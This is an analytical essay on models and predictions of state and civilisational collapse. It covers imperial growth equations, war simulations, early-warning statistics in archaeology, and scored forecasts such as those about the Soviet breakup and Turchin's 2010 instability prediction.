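dx/dt = rx(1 − exp(αt))

Here x is the area as a share of its maximum, and t is the number of years since the peak, so it is negative while the empire is growing. The expansion rate is r, and α is the rate at which the burden of running the empire grows. Long before the peak, exp(αt) is almost zero, and the empire grows by nearly the same percentage every year. At the peak, exp(αt) reaches one and cancels the growth. After that, the burden outweighs the gains, and the empire loses a growing percentage of its land each year. The researchers see this as a mathematical version of Tainter's diminishing returns.

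Roman and colleagues estimate that the British Empire peaked in 1923, with an expansion rate of 1.3 per cent a year and a burden that grew by 7 per cent a year. By these figures, the burden cancelled about 12 per cent of the growth in 1893 and half of it in 1913, and the empire would have been shrinking by 4 per cent a year in 1943. As separate support, they cite the increase from about 1,000 overseas colonial officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, which is growth of 5 to 7 per cent a year.

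They fitted the same curve to 14 empires, including the Islamic Caliphate, the Mughals and Nazi Germany. The typical error was between 3 and 11 per cent of an empire's greatest area, a close fit for an equation with so few parameters.

The fitted values of α make it hard to believe that the equation measures administration, however. The burden doubles about every 1,300 years for the Caliphate, although the data cover only 323 years, and about once a month for Imperial Japan. When α is as small as the Caliphate's, the curve is almost a symmetrical bell, not the lopsided decline the researchers describe as common to all 14. The burden also depends only on time, so an empire that gave up half its provinces would have the same burden the next year as if it had kept them, which doesn't fit Tainter's argument.

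### Conquest and civil war in the Old World

Roman and colleagues treat each empire separately. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulates wars between many states across Europe, Asia and much of Africa, from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE in two-year steps. Each state has farmers and a smaller class of warriors who live off the farmers' surplus. A state can take a neighbouring region if it can send at least 20 per cent more warriors there than the defender. Distant wars need more men to carry supplies, so every state eventually stops expanding. From 1000 BCE, nomads on the steppe begin to fight on horseback, and the states they threaten improve their armies and grow much larger.

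For internal crises, Bennett relies on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone and later Turchin developed. In this theory, population growth can cause all three of the pressures that Hoyer and colleagues saw in Qing China. When the population grows faster than the harvest, prices rise, poor families move to the towns and young people struggle to find work. The government needs a larger army, but inflation reduces the value of its taxes. The elite also grows, until there are too few estates and offices for everyone who expects one. Those who miss out then form rival factions, and a government that cannot pay its soldiers has little defence against them.

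Turchin expressed the financial part of the theory in two equations, which Wittmann and Kuehn (2024), in *The Demographic-Wealth model for cliodynamics*, set out. The equation for the state's reserves, S, is

dS/dt = ρN(1 − N/k) − βN

where N is the population, k is the number of people the land can support, ρ sets how much revenue the state can raise and β is its spending per person. The surplus per person shrinks as the land fills up, but spending per person stays the same. If ρ is 1 and β is 0.25, the reserves begin to fall once the population passes 75 per cent of the limit. The limit itself then drops, because the model assumes that a strong state helps the land to support more people. Eventually the reserves run out and the state disappears for good.

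Wittmann and Kuehn changed the assumptions about how a state gains and spends its wealth, and produced a model in which states can rise and fall repeatedly. The original and revised models draw on the same family of theories, so those theories do not even determine whether a collapse is permanent. Wittmann and Kuehn also warn that historical data will usually be too limited to match such a model to a particular case.

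Bennett reduces the theory to one rule. Warriors keep having children after their state stops expanding, and when their numbers in any region reach 85 per cent of what the land reserved for them can support, the state splits in two and the halves fight each other.

Across 32 runs, about 30 per cent of states ended in this kind of internal crisis, and other states annexed the rest. All the largest empires ended in internal crisis, since few rivals were strong enough to conquer them. States that started with a small population on open farmland lasted about 500 years. Their successors lasted only about 200 years because they began with more warriors.

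The average of the runs accounts for 73 per cent of the variation in where large states existed over the 3,000 years. The simulation also reproduces the sudden growth of the largest states around 600 BCE, when they quadrupled in size within two centuries. It is less accurate after 500 CE, when it produces a few huge empires in Europe and South Asia instead of the many smaller states that existed.

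The 30 per cent comes from the simulation, not from a count of real states. The share of real collapses could be quite different, because the figure depends partly on the 85 per cent rule and because a civil war that divides a state does not always reduce its complexity.

Bennett also had to supply a lot of history in advance, including where the first states arose and when new farmland opened up, and adjusted other settings to match the historical record. For example, nomadic tribes in the simulation unite once the farming states within their reach have about 6 million people. Bennett chose that figure because it produced the first confederation and the Persian Empire at the right time. If armies in the Near East start using camels in 600 BCE instead of 900 BCE, the figure has to fall to 4 million to keep the western dates right, but the eastern nomads then unite 300 years too early.

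Even with all these settings fixed, chance could change the order of events. In about one run in eight, the first nomadic confederation appeared in East Asia instead of north of the Black Sea, and several hundred years late.

### Collapse at the height of power

*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models a state as a group of factions that repeatedly decide whether to stay or rebel. Those that stay pool their income and divide it according to political power, so powerful factions receive more and become more powerful. A faction that rebels keeps its own income, minus a penalty, and gains political standing.

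Suppose two factions each produce half of a state's income, and rebelling costs a faction 10 per cent of the total. A rebel would keep 40 per cent, so the weaker faction has a reason to rebel once its share of the state's income falls below that. With many factions, each rebellion leaves less to divide among those that remain, which may give another faction a reason to rebel. Even if the rebellions stop early, they weaken the poorest loyal factions, and the next wave is more likely to succeed. The leading faction is therefore strongest just before the state falls apart. Rebellion then spreads power more evenly, until sharing becomes worthwhile again.

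The model produces long periods of stability, sudden collapses and recoveries. Lawson and Oak changed its rules in several ways to see whether this pattern depended on the details. Small random disturbances made little difference, but moderate ones made the lifespan of a state unpredictable. Large ones stopped the factions from joining or leaving the state together.

They did not test the model on a full set of historical data, leaving that to others. Their examples, which they say they chose selectively, include Persia under Xerxes, Alexander's empire in 323 BCE and the Mongols. Alexander's empire is fairly weak evidence, because his sudden death explains its division at least as well as inequality among his followers does. The claim about peak power also needs a comparison with powerful rulers whose states survived them. Ciliberti's finding that empires often ended at close to their usual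 size is compatible with the claim, but an empire's size does not show how its government shared power.

### Why a good fit is not a forecast

Two of these papers give very different accounts of how the Mongol Empire and the Islamic Caliphate ended, yet both accounts seem to fit. Lawson and Oak include both empires among the states that collapsed at the height of their power, while Roman and colleagues describe long declines after the Mongol Empire peaked in 1292 and the Caliphate in 747.

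The fit for the Mongol Empire depends on how the researchers prepared the data. The recorded area fell from 24 million square kilometres in 1309 to 11 million in 1310. Roman and colleagues smoothed out this drop because they thought it reflected how compilers record territory. That is plausible for the Mongols, whose empire had been dividing for some time. But they also smoothed out Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822. That loss was real, since Brazil declared independence in 1822, and a model of decline should have to explain such losses.

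Their curve for China's Qing dynasty continues after 1912 with the Republic of China. For 1949 and 1979 it shows only the area that the Republic governed from Taiwan, so it falls almost to zero, although the mainland had passed to another Chinese government.

Roman and colleagues also limit the model to empires that expanded aggressively and cheaply, dominated their region while they grew, and kept broadly the same institutions. They exclude Rome because its expansion relied on costly administration and was followed by a long period of stability. This is an odd omission from a mathematical version of Tainter's theory, since Rome is his main example. They exclude Byzantium and the Ottomans partly because both reorganised themselves repeatedly and faced strong rivals. They include the Delhi Sultanate, although they call it borderline and have to treat its successive dynasties as one project.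 A theory may reasonably have a limited scope, but a forecaster using this one would need to know in advance whether a present-day state was going to reform itself, which is a large part of what the forecast is supposed to find out.

The fits also use each empire's whole recorded course, including its decline, whereas a forecaster in 1893 would have had data only on the rise. According to the equation, Britain's burden had by then lowered its growth from 1.31 to 1.15 per cent a year. Such a small change would have been very hard to detect in patchy records of territory, and without detecting it nobody could have estimated when the peak would come.

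In *A Simple Model of the Rise and Fall of Civilizations*, Nyman, Ormerod and Bentley (2023) simulate people who copy one another and occasionally invent something new. By adjusting three parameters, they can produce societies that range from fairly equal to almost completely dominated by one place. This flexibility, which they present as a strength, is a weakness for forecasting because a model that can match almost any outcome rules out very little.

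To test Roman and colleagues' equation on unseen data, researchers would first need a rule for choosing empires using only what was known at the time. They would cut off each record before the decline, fit the equation to the earlier part, and write down the predicted peak and rate of decline before looking at the rest. The sample would have to include empires that stabilised or recovered. The predictions would also need to beat simple ones, such as that the empire will stay the same size or that it faces the average risk of ending. Researchers could test Bennett's simulation similarly by choosing its settings using only the western half of the map, then checking how well they worked in East Asia.

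### Critical slowing down

Early-warning signals require less theory. Many systems have a tipping point, beyond which they move quickly to a different state and do not easily return. As a system approaches its tipping point, it usually recovers more slowly from small shocks. Scientists call this critical slowing down and have observed it in living organisms, ecosystems and the climate. For example, a village that used to recover from a bad harvest in one year might need several, and the next bad harvest may come before it has recovered.

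Slower recovery has two measurable effects. Each year resembles the year before more closely, because old shocks have not worn off, and the overall swings become larger, because shocks pile up. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, give the standard formulas:

autocorrelation = exp(−κΔt)

variance = σ²/(2κ)

Autocorrelation measures how closely each observation resembles the previous one, and variance measures the size of the swings. κ is the recovery rate, Δt is the time between observations, and σ is the strength of the random shocks. If a society recovers half of its losses in one year, the autocorrelation of yearly figures is 0.5. If it needs seven years to do so, the autocorrelation rises to 0.91 and the variance is seven times as large. Variance also rises when the shocks get stronger, so it is a less reliable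 warning sign than autocorrelation.

Researchers remove the long-term trend from a series of measurements and calculate both figures in a window that moves forward through time. They then check whether each figure rises, often with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the values always rise and −1 if they always fall.

### Neolithic farmers and Pueblo builders

In most parts of Europe, the population grew after the first farmers arrived and then fell within a few hundred years, according to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*. The archaeologist Sean Downey and his colleagues looked for early-warning signals before these falls, using a catalogue of radiocarbon dates from the European Neolithic, which began about 8,000 years ago, according to the University of Maryland's *New Research By Sean Downey and Randall Haas Uncovers Warning Signs*. They found that communities were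 in most danger when they had not fully recovered from one setback before the next. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016), a news report on the research, says that they also reversed the test, using the signals to predict which communities would collapse, and found the signals very accurate.

The data are better suited to showing the booms and busts than to this test. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* found that population curves based on radiocarbon dates agreed with the share of young people in cemeteries, which is good evidence that the large changes were real. But a single radiocarbon date can cover many decades, so some of the autocorrelation in such a curve comes from adding dates together, which makes neighbouring years look alike whether or not the population was recovering slowly.

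Tree rings avoid this problem. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) counted the trees that people in the American Southwest felled for building each year over about eight centuries. Construction rose and fell several times between 500 and 1300 CE, and each decline came with changes in where people lived and how they built and made pottery. The researchers reasoned that people build less regularly when they are insecure or losing faith in their society, so a slow recovery in construction might indicate a wider loss of resilience.

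The study covered five periods of growing construction, each of which ended in a sharp fall. Autocorrelation and variance both rose during four of them. Based on 1,000 random data sets with similar fluctuations, the estimated probability of such a consistent rise in autocorrelation occurring by chance was 0.0038. Climate alone could not explain the falls in construction, because the maize harvest also dipped severely at times without a collapse following.

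The exception was the last of the five periods, which had the most dramatic ending but no clear warning. All the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. The climate worsened severely at the same time, so a strong shock may have overwhelmed a society that was not especially fragile. The researchers add that the period may have been too short for a trend to show.

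This is the better of the two archaeological tests, because the data are yearly and the result held up when the team changed the window size and smoothing method. But the rise could have happened even if the society was as resilient as before, because the team measured periods when construction was growing. Larger counts tend to have larger swings. When people fell only a few trees a year, chance differences in how many survive for archaeologists to find can also hide any resemblance between one year's count and the next. As the counts grow, that resemblance becomes easier to see, which could raise autocorrelation.

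### Looking only at systems that collapsed

Boettiger and Hastings (2012) raise a more general objection in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They argue that researchers who search for signals only in systems that collapsed will find too many. The fallacy is a mistake about probability. In a California trial, an expert calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the court convicted a man who matched it. But a city of millions might contain several innocent people who match. Similarly, a signal such as drought may be common where no collapse follows.

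Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that fluctuate around a stable level but die out if they fall below a threshold. Conditions never changed, so none of the populations was approaching a tipping point, but 266 of them died out by chance. Many of these showed rising variance or autocorrelation just before dying out, and the trends were significantly stronger than in otherwise identical populations that survived. A population crosses the threshold by chance only through a quick run of losses, which raises both measures.

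These were not successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse. The ecologist John Drake suggested in reply that the pattern might help predict chance collapses too. Boettiger and Hastings answered in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) that any large chance deviation produces the same pattern, whether the population then recovers or dies out. Recovery is usually more likely, because the population still has a strong tendency to return to its stable level.

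They suggested two ways to avoid the bias. One was to fit a specific model of an approaching tipping point, which gave no false warnings in the 266 cases. The other was to run experiments with many identical systems and record every outcome. Archaeologists can't rerun the history of the Southwest, but they could apply the same test to periods that did not end in collapse.

The archaeological studies are open to this objection to different degrees. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) began with two known upheavals in the Southwest. The Pueblo tree-ring study also chose periods that ended in collapse. It left out the collapse itself by stopping when construction began to decline, but Boettiger and Hastings argue that no such cut-off reliably removes the bias, because nobody knows exactly where the stable level was. The study's comparison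 with random data shows that the trends are unusual for an ordinary series of that kind, but not how unusual they are for a series that ends in collapse by chance.

Downey and his colleagues asked the right question in their reversed test, because they started from the warning signal. But most regions of Neolithic Europe eventually had a population bust, so anyone who predicted a collapse everywhere would also have been right most of the time.

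### Warnings that no collapse follows

Researchers can count false alarms directly in stock markets, because investors record prices whether or not a crash follows. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, found that prices became more variable before every known crash it examined, but without the slower recovery that the theory predicts. Seven other strong rises in variability were not followed by a crash.

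Results from nature are also mixed. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, found that the signals were of limited use in lakes, which were among the first places where ecologists had hoped to use them. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), researchers could not get a usable warning of honey bee colony collapse from hive temperatures. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but never reach a tipping point. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that fairly simple model ecosystems can also collapse without showing the usual signals.

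The value of a warning depends on its false-alarm rate and on how common collapse is. Suppose that 1,000 states each have a 3.3 per cent chance of ending in the next decade, equivalent to an average lifespan of 300 years. About 33 will end. If the signal appears in four out of five of those, as it did in the Pueblo periods, it will correctly identify about 26. The table shows the results for three invented false-alarm rates.

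| Surviving states that show the signal | Correct warnings | False alarms | Chance that a warning is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 48 | 35% |
| 20% | 26 | 193 | 12% |
| 50% | 26 | 484 | 5% |

At a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, a state is nearly four times as likely as the base rate to end after a warning, but seven in eight warnings are still wrong. The chance of a collapse specifically is even lower. Reacting only to very strong signals would reduce false alarms but miss more of the states that were about to end. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends measuring this trade-off for each set of data before using the data to give warnings. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, advises researchers to treat the signals as a reason to investigate further, not as firm predictions.

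A correct warning may also come far too early to be useful. IFLScience's *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations* reports that Downey found warning signs in the Paris Basin from about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, and that the population fell about 6,225 years ago. The earlier sign came nearly six centuries before the fall, longer than most states have lasted.

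## Predictions that named a society and a date

Some forecasters have named a country and said when it would fall. They worked from death records, army sizes or what they saw around them, and a few became famous for being right. A forecaster can be right that a country will fall but wrong about the date or cause, so these three parts of a prediction need to be judged separately.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Several people had predicted its end in print while most specialists thought it was secure.

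### Forecasts of the Soviet collapse

Andrei Amalrik, a Russian dissident, wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1969. He took the year in the title from George Orwell's novel, but according to Time's *An Apocalyptic View of Russia's Future*, published soon after the essay reached the West, he expected the country to explode between 1980 and 1985 in "anarchy, violence and intense national hatred".

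Amalrik predicted that China would attack the Soviet Union "somewhere between 1975 and 1980", once it had enough nuclear weapons, and that the United States would not help the Soviet side. A long war would force Moscow to withdraw its troops from Europe, and it would lose its Eastern European allies. Riots would then break out in Russian cities, the army would fall apart trying to suppress them, and a lost battle or a disturbance in Moscow would bring down the regime. In extracts translated as *Russians and Freedom* (1970), Amalrik adds that the horrors of the Russian revolutions would seem idyllic by comparison.

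The war with China at the centre of Amalrik's forecast never happened. Eastern Europe did break away first, as he predicted, but it did so in 1989 because the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, chose not to send in troops. The Soviet Union ended six years after the latest date Amalrik gave. Fighting broke out in the Caucasus, Moldova and Central Asia, but not the general bloodshed he expected. Amalrik was right that the regime was stagnating and that nationalism would help to break it up.

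Amalrik's reputation has depended on when people judged him. *Notes on Andrei Amalrik* quotes a fellow dissident whose KGB jailers gloated in 1984 that Amalrik was dead and the Soviet Union was still standing. After 1991 he looked prophetic. Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, summarise what he wrote about discontent, stagnation and nationalism, but their summary omits the war with China he predicted.

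The French demographer Emmanuel Todd published *La Chute finale* (The Final Fall) in 1976. *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society*, an article in Reaction, quotes his prediction that "in ten, twenty or thirty years, an astonished world" would see the Soviet Union dissolve. It dissolved in 1991, within his range of about 1986 to 2006.

Todd relied on death records instead of the usual figures for output and weapons. Infant mortality in Russia and Ukraine rose between 1970 and 1974, and suicides also increased. Lipset and Bence describe similar findings by Murray Feshbach, an American demographer, and note that such declines in health did not occur in industrial countries outside the communist world. Rising infant mortality was good evidence that something was badly wrong, but it was a symptom and does not explain why the Communist Party lost control when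 it did.

Todd's window was wide, but he probably did not succeed by luck alone. The Political Instability Task Force's data suggest that central authority collapses in about 0.5 per cent of states each year. At that rate, a randomly chosen country has about a 9 per cent chance of a first such collapse between 10 and 30 years from now. The chance for Amalrik's six-year window would have been about 3 per cent.

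### Randall Collins and the fifteen republics

The American sociologist Randall Collins reached a similar conclusion from geography. Brzechczyn explains his theory in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*, a Polish article comparing two forecasts of the fall of communism. In this theory, large, rich states tend to expand, especially if they have few neighbours and natural borders. States surrounded by enemies tend to break up, as do empires that can't afford to hold their territory.

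Russia had long benefited from its position on the edge of Europe, but by the 1970s it faced NATO in the west and China in the south. In Collins's figures, the Soviet Union and its allies had 478 million people, compared with 493 million in the NATO countries and 960 million in China. NATO's economies produced 3.7 times as much as the Soviet bloc's. Collins concluded that the Soviet Union would eventually break up after a military defeat or a political crisis, and that the breakup would speed up once it began. He expected the country to split along the borders of its fifteen republics, which already had nominal governments of their own.

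The country did break up that way, and neither Amalrik nor Todd described it so exactly. The forecast's date is much less clear. Collins first presented the forecast in lectures in 1980 and published it in 1986. Brzechczyn quotes a passage that puts Russia's long fragmentation in the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries. Lipset and Bence quote another, in which the likelihood of extensive decline becomes "very high before the 21st century". *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* gives the period as 30 to 50 years, which would mean 2010 to 2030. According to the published summary of *The future decline of the Russian Empire* (1986), the chapter containing the forecast, geopolitical patterns usually take between fifty years and several centuries to have an effect, although borders change in "sudden jerks".

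A reader could choose whichever of these dates suited the argument. If Collins meant 30 to 50 years, the break-up happened about two decades earlier than predicted.

Collins reviewed his prediction in a 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*. He argued that sociologists can predict such events if they have the right theory and accurate data, and offered the Soviet collapse as proof. In a mailing-list exchange that October, headed *Re: collapse*, Edward Tiryakian suggested that anyone who checked Collins's writings from before 1990 might question how much he had predicted. Stephen Sanderson replied that the prediction was genuine but might have been lucky, because Collins's explanation was not necessarily the right one.

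Brzechczyn's other forecaster, the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak, shows why Sanderson was right to be cautious. Around 1980 Nowak also predicted the fall of communism, but from a theory of revolt. In his model, people stay quiet when the state controls little of their lives or so much that they can no longer organise. They rebel when control is between these extremes, and even failed revolts help to change the system. Collins, by contrast, thought that popular revolt was unlikely while the state was strong, and that separatist movements would become powerful only after the centre had weakened.

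Both men foresaw the fall, but they disagreed about its main cause. Nowak's theory fits well with events in Poland, where the trade union Solidarity survived a ban and then won an election in 1989. Collins's theory fits the Soviet Union better, but the break-up alone is not proof that military overstretch caused it, because falling oil revenue, failed economic reforms and Gorbachev's decisions are also plausible causes.

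### What the specialists expected

Lipset and Bence describe a 1969 collection of articles on the Soviet Union's future, edited by the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski. Six of the fourteen specialists who contributed treated collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. But by the 1970s many people believed that the Soviet economy was about 60 per cent as large as the American one, which was far too high. In 1987, nearly all Western specialists still thought that Gorbachev's reforms would stay within the communist system.

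Even Brzezinski, who had warned of decay for two decades, did not foresee how quickly the Soviet Union would break up. Shortly before it did, he listed five possible futures for the country, including fragmentation, but he thought several years of inconclusive turmoil were more likely.

Lipset and Bence argue that the specialists' accounts of the Soviet Union should have allowed for what happened, even if they did not foresee what Gorbachev would do. Most of the accounts did not allow for it. Lipset and Bence partly blame politics. The right thought the Soviet state was too powerful to fall from within, while much of the left saw it as a flawed version of something worthwhile.

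Declassified estimates show that American intelligence had a mixed record in predicting the Soviet collapse. *The CIA Vindicated*, published in The National Interest, disputes the agencies' reputation for having missed it completely. In November 1990 they gave roughly even odds that conditions would continue to deteriorate over the next year without reaching anarchy, and no more than a one in five chance each to anarchy, military intervention and recovery. By the middle of 1991 they thought a revolution would probably remove the Communist Party from power within five years, but the party lost power within a few months.

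| Forecaster | Expected date | Did the state fall? | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amalrik, 1969 | 1980–1985 | Yes | Six years too early | Right about stagnation and nationalism, wrong about war with China |
| Todd, 1976 | About 1986–2006 | Yes | Right, within a wide window | Identified symptoms more than a cause |
| Collins, 1980 | 2010–2030, on one reading | Yes | About two decades too late | Overstretch is plausible but unproven |
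| US intelligence, mid-1991 | By 1996 | Yes | Right, but only months ahead | Right that the system was already breaking down |

Todd has the best claim to having predicted the date, and Collins to having predicted how the country broke up. Nobody in the table clearly identified the cause. All four are credited with predicting a "collapse", though that word is debatable. The Soviet state ended, and Russia's economy shrank by roughly 40 per cent in the 1990s. But the republics kept most of their ministries, schools and railways, so the loss of complexity was much smaller than in Mycenaean Greece.

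### Famine in the 1970s

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". Later editions changed the date to the 1970s and 1980s. He reasoned that population was growing faster than farmers could increase the food supply.

Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, including in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but this was far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted, and the world's death rate fell. Food production also grew faster than he had thought it could. Farmers in Asia planted new varieties of wheat and rice and used more fertiliser, and India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and the early 1970s.

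Ehrlich said the deaths would happen whatever emergency programmes anyone began, so his prediction cannot be defended, as some failed warnings can, on the grounds that people listened and prevented the disaster. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, wrote that its most serious flaw may have been that it was too optimistic about the future.

Ehrlich predicted the fall of a state as well as a famine. Around 1970 he told an audience in Britain that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. This prediction is unusually clear for its kind, since it gives a country, a date and a probability.

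### The United States in 2010

Igor Panarin, a Russian political scientist and former KGB analyst, began predicting in 1998 that the United States would break up in 2010. In December 2008, during the financial crisis, *The Wall Street Journal* reported his forecast that immigration, economic decline and moral decay would lead to civil war in the autumn of 2009 and a collapse of the dollar. He predicted that the country would split into six parts in the summer of 2010, with California coming under Chinese influence, Texas under Mexican influence, and Alaska returning to Russia. He put the chance of a break-up at 55 per cent.

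None of this happened. The financial crisis was real, but no state tried to leave the union and there was no civil war.

Both men gave odds, so a single miss does not prove either of them wrong. If England really had a 50 per cent chance of surviving and the United States a 45 per cent chance, the chance that both would survive was about 22 per cent. The better objection is that neither man had a good reason for such high odds. Counting every way a state can end, the post-1945 rate was about 0.09 per cent a year, which gave a typical country roughly a 3 per cent chance of ending in 30 years. Ehrlich's figure was almost twenty times that. Panarin's was several hundred times the equivalent chance for two years, so he would have needed very strong evidence about the United States.

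### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) often appears on lists of failed predictions, although Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues denied that they were predicting events for particular dates. Their computer model of the world, World3, links population, industry, food, pollution and resources such as metals and fuel. In its standard run, industry uses up the resources that are easiest to reach and must spend more to extract the rest. This leaves less to invest, so industrial output falls during the first half of the twenty-first century. Food production and health care also decline, and population falls later.

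*The Limits to Growth* (1972) concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a sudden decline. The researchers warned readers not to treat the graphs as exact predictions for particular years. One table showed how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially, which gave dates of 1981 for gold and 1992 for oil. Critics have often described these dates as predictions of when the world would run out, but the book did not predict that no more would be found, and its standard run assumed much larger supplies.

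The hundred years end in 2072, so the main claim cannot have failed yet, but researchers can compare the model's curves with what has happened so far. Gaya Herrington did this in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), using four World3 scenarios. The two that fitted best were the standard run with twice the resources, in which pollution eventually causes a collapse, and a scenario in which new technology limits the damage and the decline is milder. These two diverge mainly after 2020, so the data could not show which one the world was following.

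In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues instead adjusted the model's parameters until its curves matched recent data as closely as possible. The new version still produces overshoot and collapse, with most peaks slightly higher and a few years later than in the original standard run. Scarce resources are again the main cause, not pollution.

The two studies therefore support World3 less strongly than headlines about its accuracy suggest. Both found that it describes several decades of growth fairly well, but they favour different causes of a future decline, and Herrington's leaves open whether there will be a collapse. A model can match a period of growth without correctly predicting how it ends, which was also the difficulty with fitting a curve to the British Empire. The recalibrated model puts the downturn within about a decade, so it should be possible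 to test this prediction by the mid-2030s.

### Turchin's forecast for 2010 to 2020

In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin forecast that the United States and western Europe would probably see "growing instability" over the following ten years. He did not predict that any of these countries would collapse. He based the forecast on an explicit theory and later checked it.

The theory is the structural-demographic one, which Bennett also used to simulate civil wars. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, combine its three pressures into a Political Stress Indicator:

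Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP, the potential for mass mobilisation, rises when wages fall relative to GDP per person and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. SFD, the state's financial distress, is the national debt as a share of GDP multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The indicator multiplies its three parts, so a 25% increase in each nearly doubles it.

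EMP measures competition within the elite. Combining two of the model's formulas gives

EMP = e² / [s(1 − λw)]

where e is the elite's share of the population, s is the number of government posts per person, λ is the share of people in the labour force, and w is the relative wage. Doubling the elite's share multiplies EMP by four. But the model doesn't count the elite directly. It calculates their growing numbers from low wages, on the assumption that employers' gains allow more people to become rich. Years of low wages therefore push up two of the indicator's three parts, and an error in that assumption would matter a great deal.

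Turchin and Korotayev tested the forecast with counts of anti-government demonstrations and riots up to 2018. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed a similar pattern. Demonstrations and riots also rose in France, Italy and Spain. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast had been accurate.

Turchin was right about the direction, which was not obvious in advance. Riots had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so anyone extending the trend would have expected calm. He and Korotayev also released their data and code with the preprint, as Turchin (2020) explained on his blog, so others could check the calculations.

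In his 2010 forecast, Turchin did not specify how much instability should grow or how to measure it. A fall in both riots and demonstrations would presumably have counted as failure, but it is less clear what he would have concluded if riots had fallen while demonstrations rose. He published the details of the American model only in 2013, so readers in 2010 had no curve to compare with events.

The measures chosen in 2020 also made the prediction easier to confirm. Protest was low in 2010, so even a return to its usual level would have counted as a success. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as frequent as riots, whereas riots had been more common in the 1960s. More peaceful protest can be a sign of discontent, but it can also mean that people trust the police not to shoot. Turchin and Korotayev left out government crises, purges and revolutions, the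 events closest to a breakdown of the state, because these are too rare in Western democracies to show a trend.

The evidence from Britain and the rest of Europe is weaker. The structural-demographic study of Britain appeared in 2017, when most of the decade was over. Protests peaked at different times in the five countries before 2010, but afterwards they rose almost together. The later rise may have had a common cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, which made protests easier to organise. A better test would compare countries where the indicator was high with countries where it was low.

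The date has also become more flexible. Turchin and Korotayev say the forecast was for the whole decade, not a particular year. But Time reported that Turchin's model showed turmoil reaching boiling point around 2020, and that he said such crises can last five to 15 years, so he could count unrest as late as 2035 as part of the crisis he predicted.

Events since 2018 mostly fit the forecast. In 2020, the police killing of George Floyd led to protests and riots across the United States, during a pandemic that the theory had not predicted. A crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, Donald Trump survived two apparent assassination attempts in 2024, and gunmen killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. France had widespread riots in 2023 and England in 2024. But by December 2026, none of the five countries had gone through a revolution, a civil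 war or a collapse. Turchin can fairly claim to have foreseen a more turbulent period, but these events have not shown that his theory can predict when a state will break down.

### Do such predictions usually fail?

Nearly all predictions of collapse probably fail, as most people who write about them assume, but nobody has confirmed this by counting because there is no complete list of such predictions. The cases above can't substitute for one because they were chosen for being famous.

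People remember striking successes, and later forecasters cite them to make their own predictions more credible. When people laughed at Panarin, he pointed out that they had also laughed at Todd. The Japan Times' *Putin unable to control infighting among elite* (2013) begins by saying that Amalrik was right about the Soviet Union, then predicts that Vladimir Putin's regime will probably fall apart for the same reason, "perhaps this year". Putin won another presidential election in 2024. People also remember spectacular failures such as Ehrlich's, but they forget the ordinary article predicting that some government will fall within five years, whether or not the prediction was right.

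Forecasters rarely keep a record of how their predictions turn out. In *How the Cold War Might End: An Exercise in Faulty Prediction* (1992), the historian John Lewis Gaddis revisited one of his own predictions and argued that historians who make them should keep such a record.

Many predictions are also too vague to score, and those without a date can't be shown wrong because the event could still happen. In 2002 Todd published a book on the breakdown of the American order. He may have been right if a decline in American influence is enough, but so far he has been wrong if the United States had to lose its position as the leading military power.

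The 1969 collection of articles on the Soviet future is the closest thing to a fair sample of forecasts, because it includes the views of all fourteen writers, not only those who turned out to be right. But it covers one country, and treating collapse as a serious possibility is not the same as predicting it. Technology forecasting has better samples. In 2002 Richard Albright had experts score a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967 as likely by the end of the century. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, and fewer than half of the others. The experts could score the forecasts because the list was fixed in advance and had a deadline.

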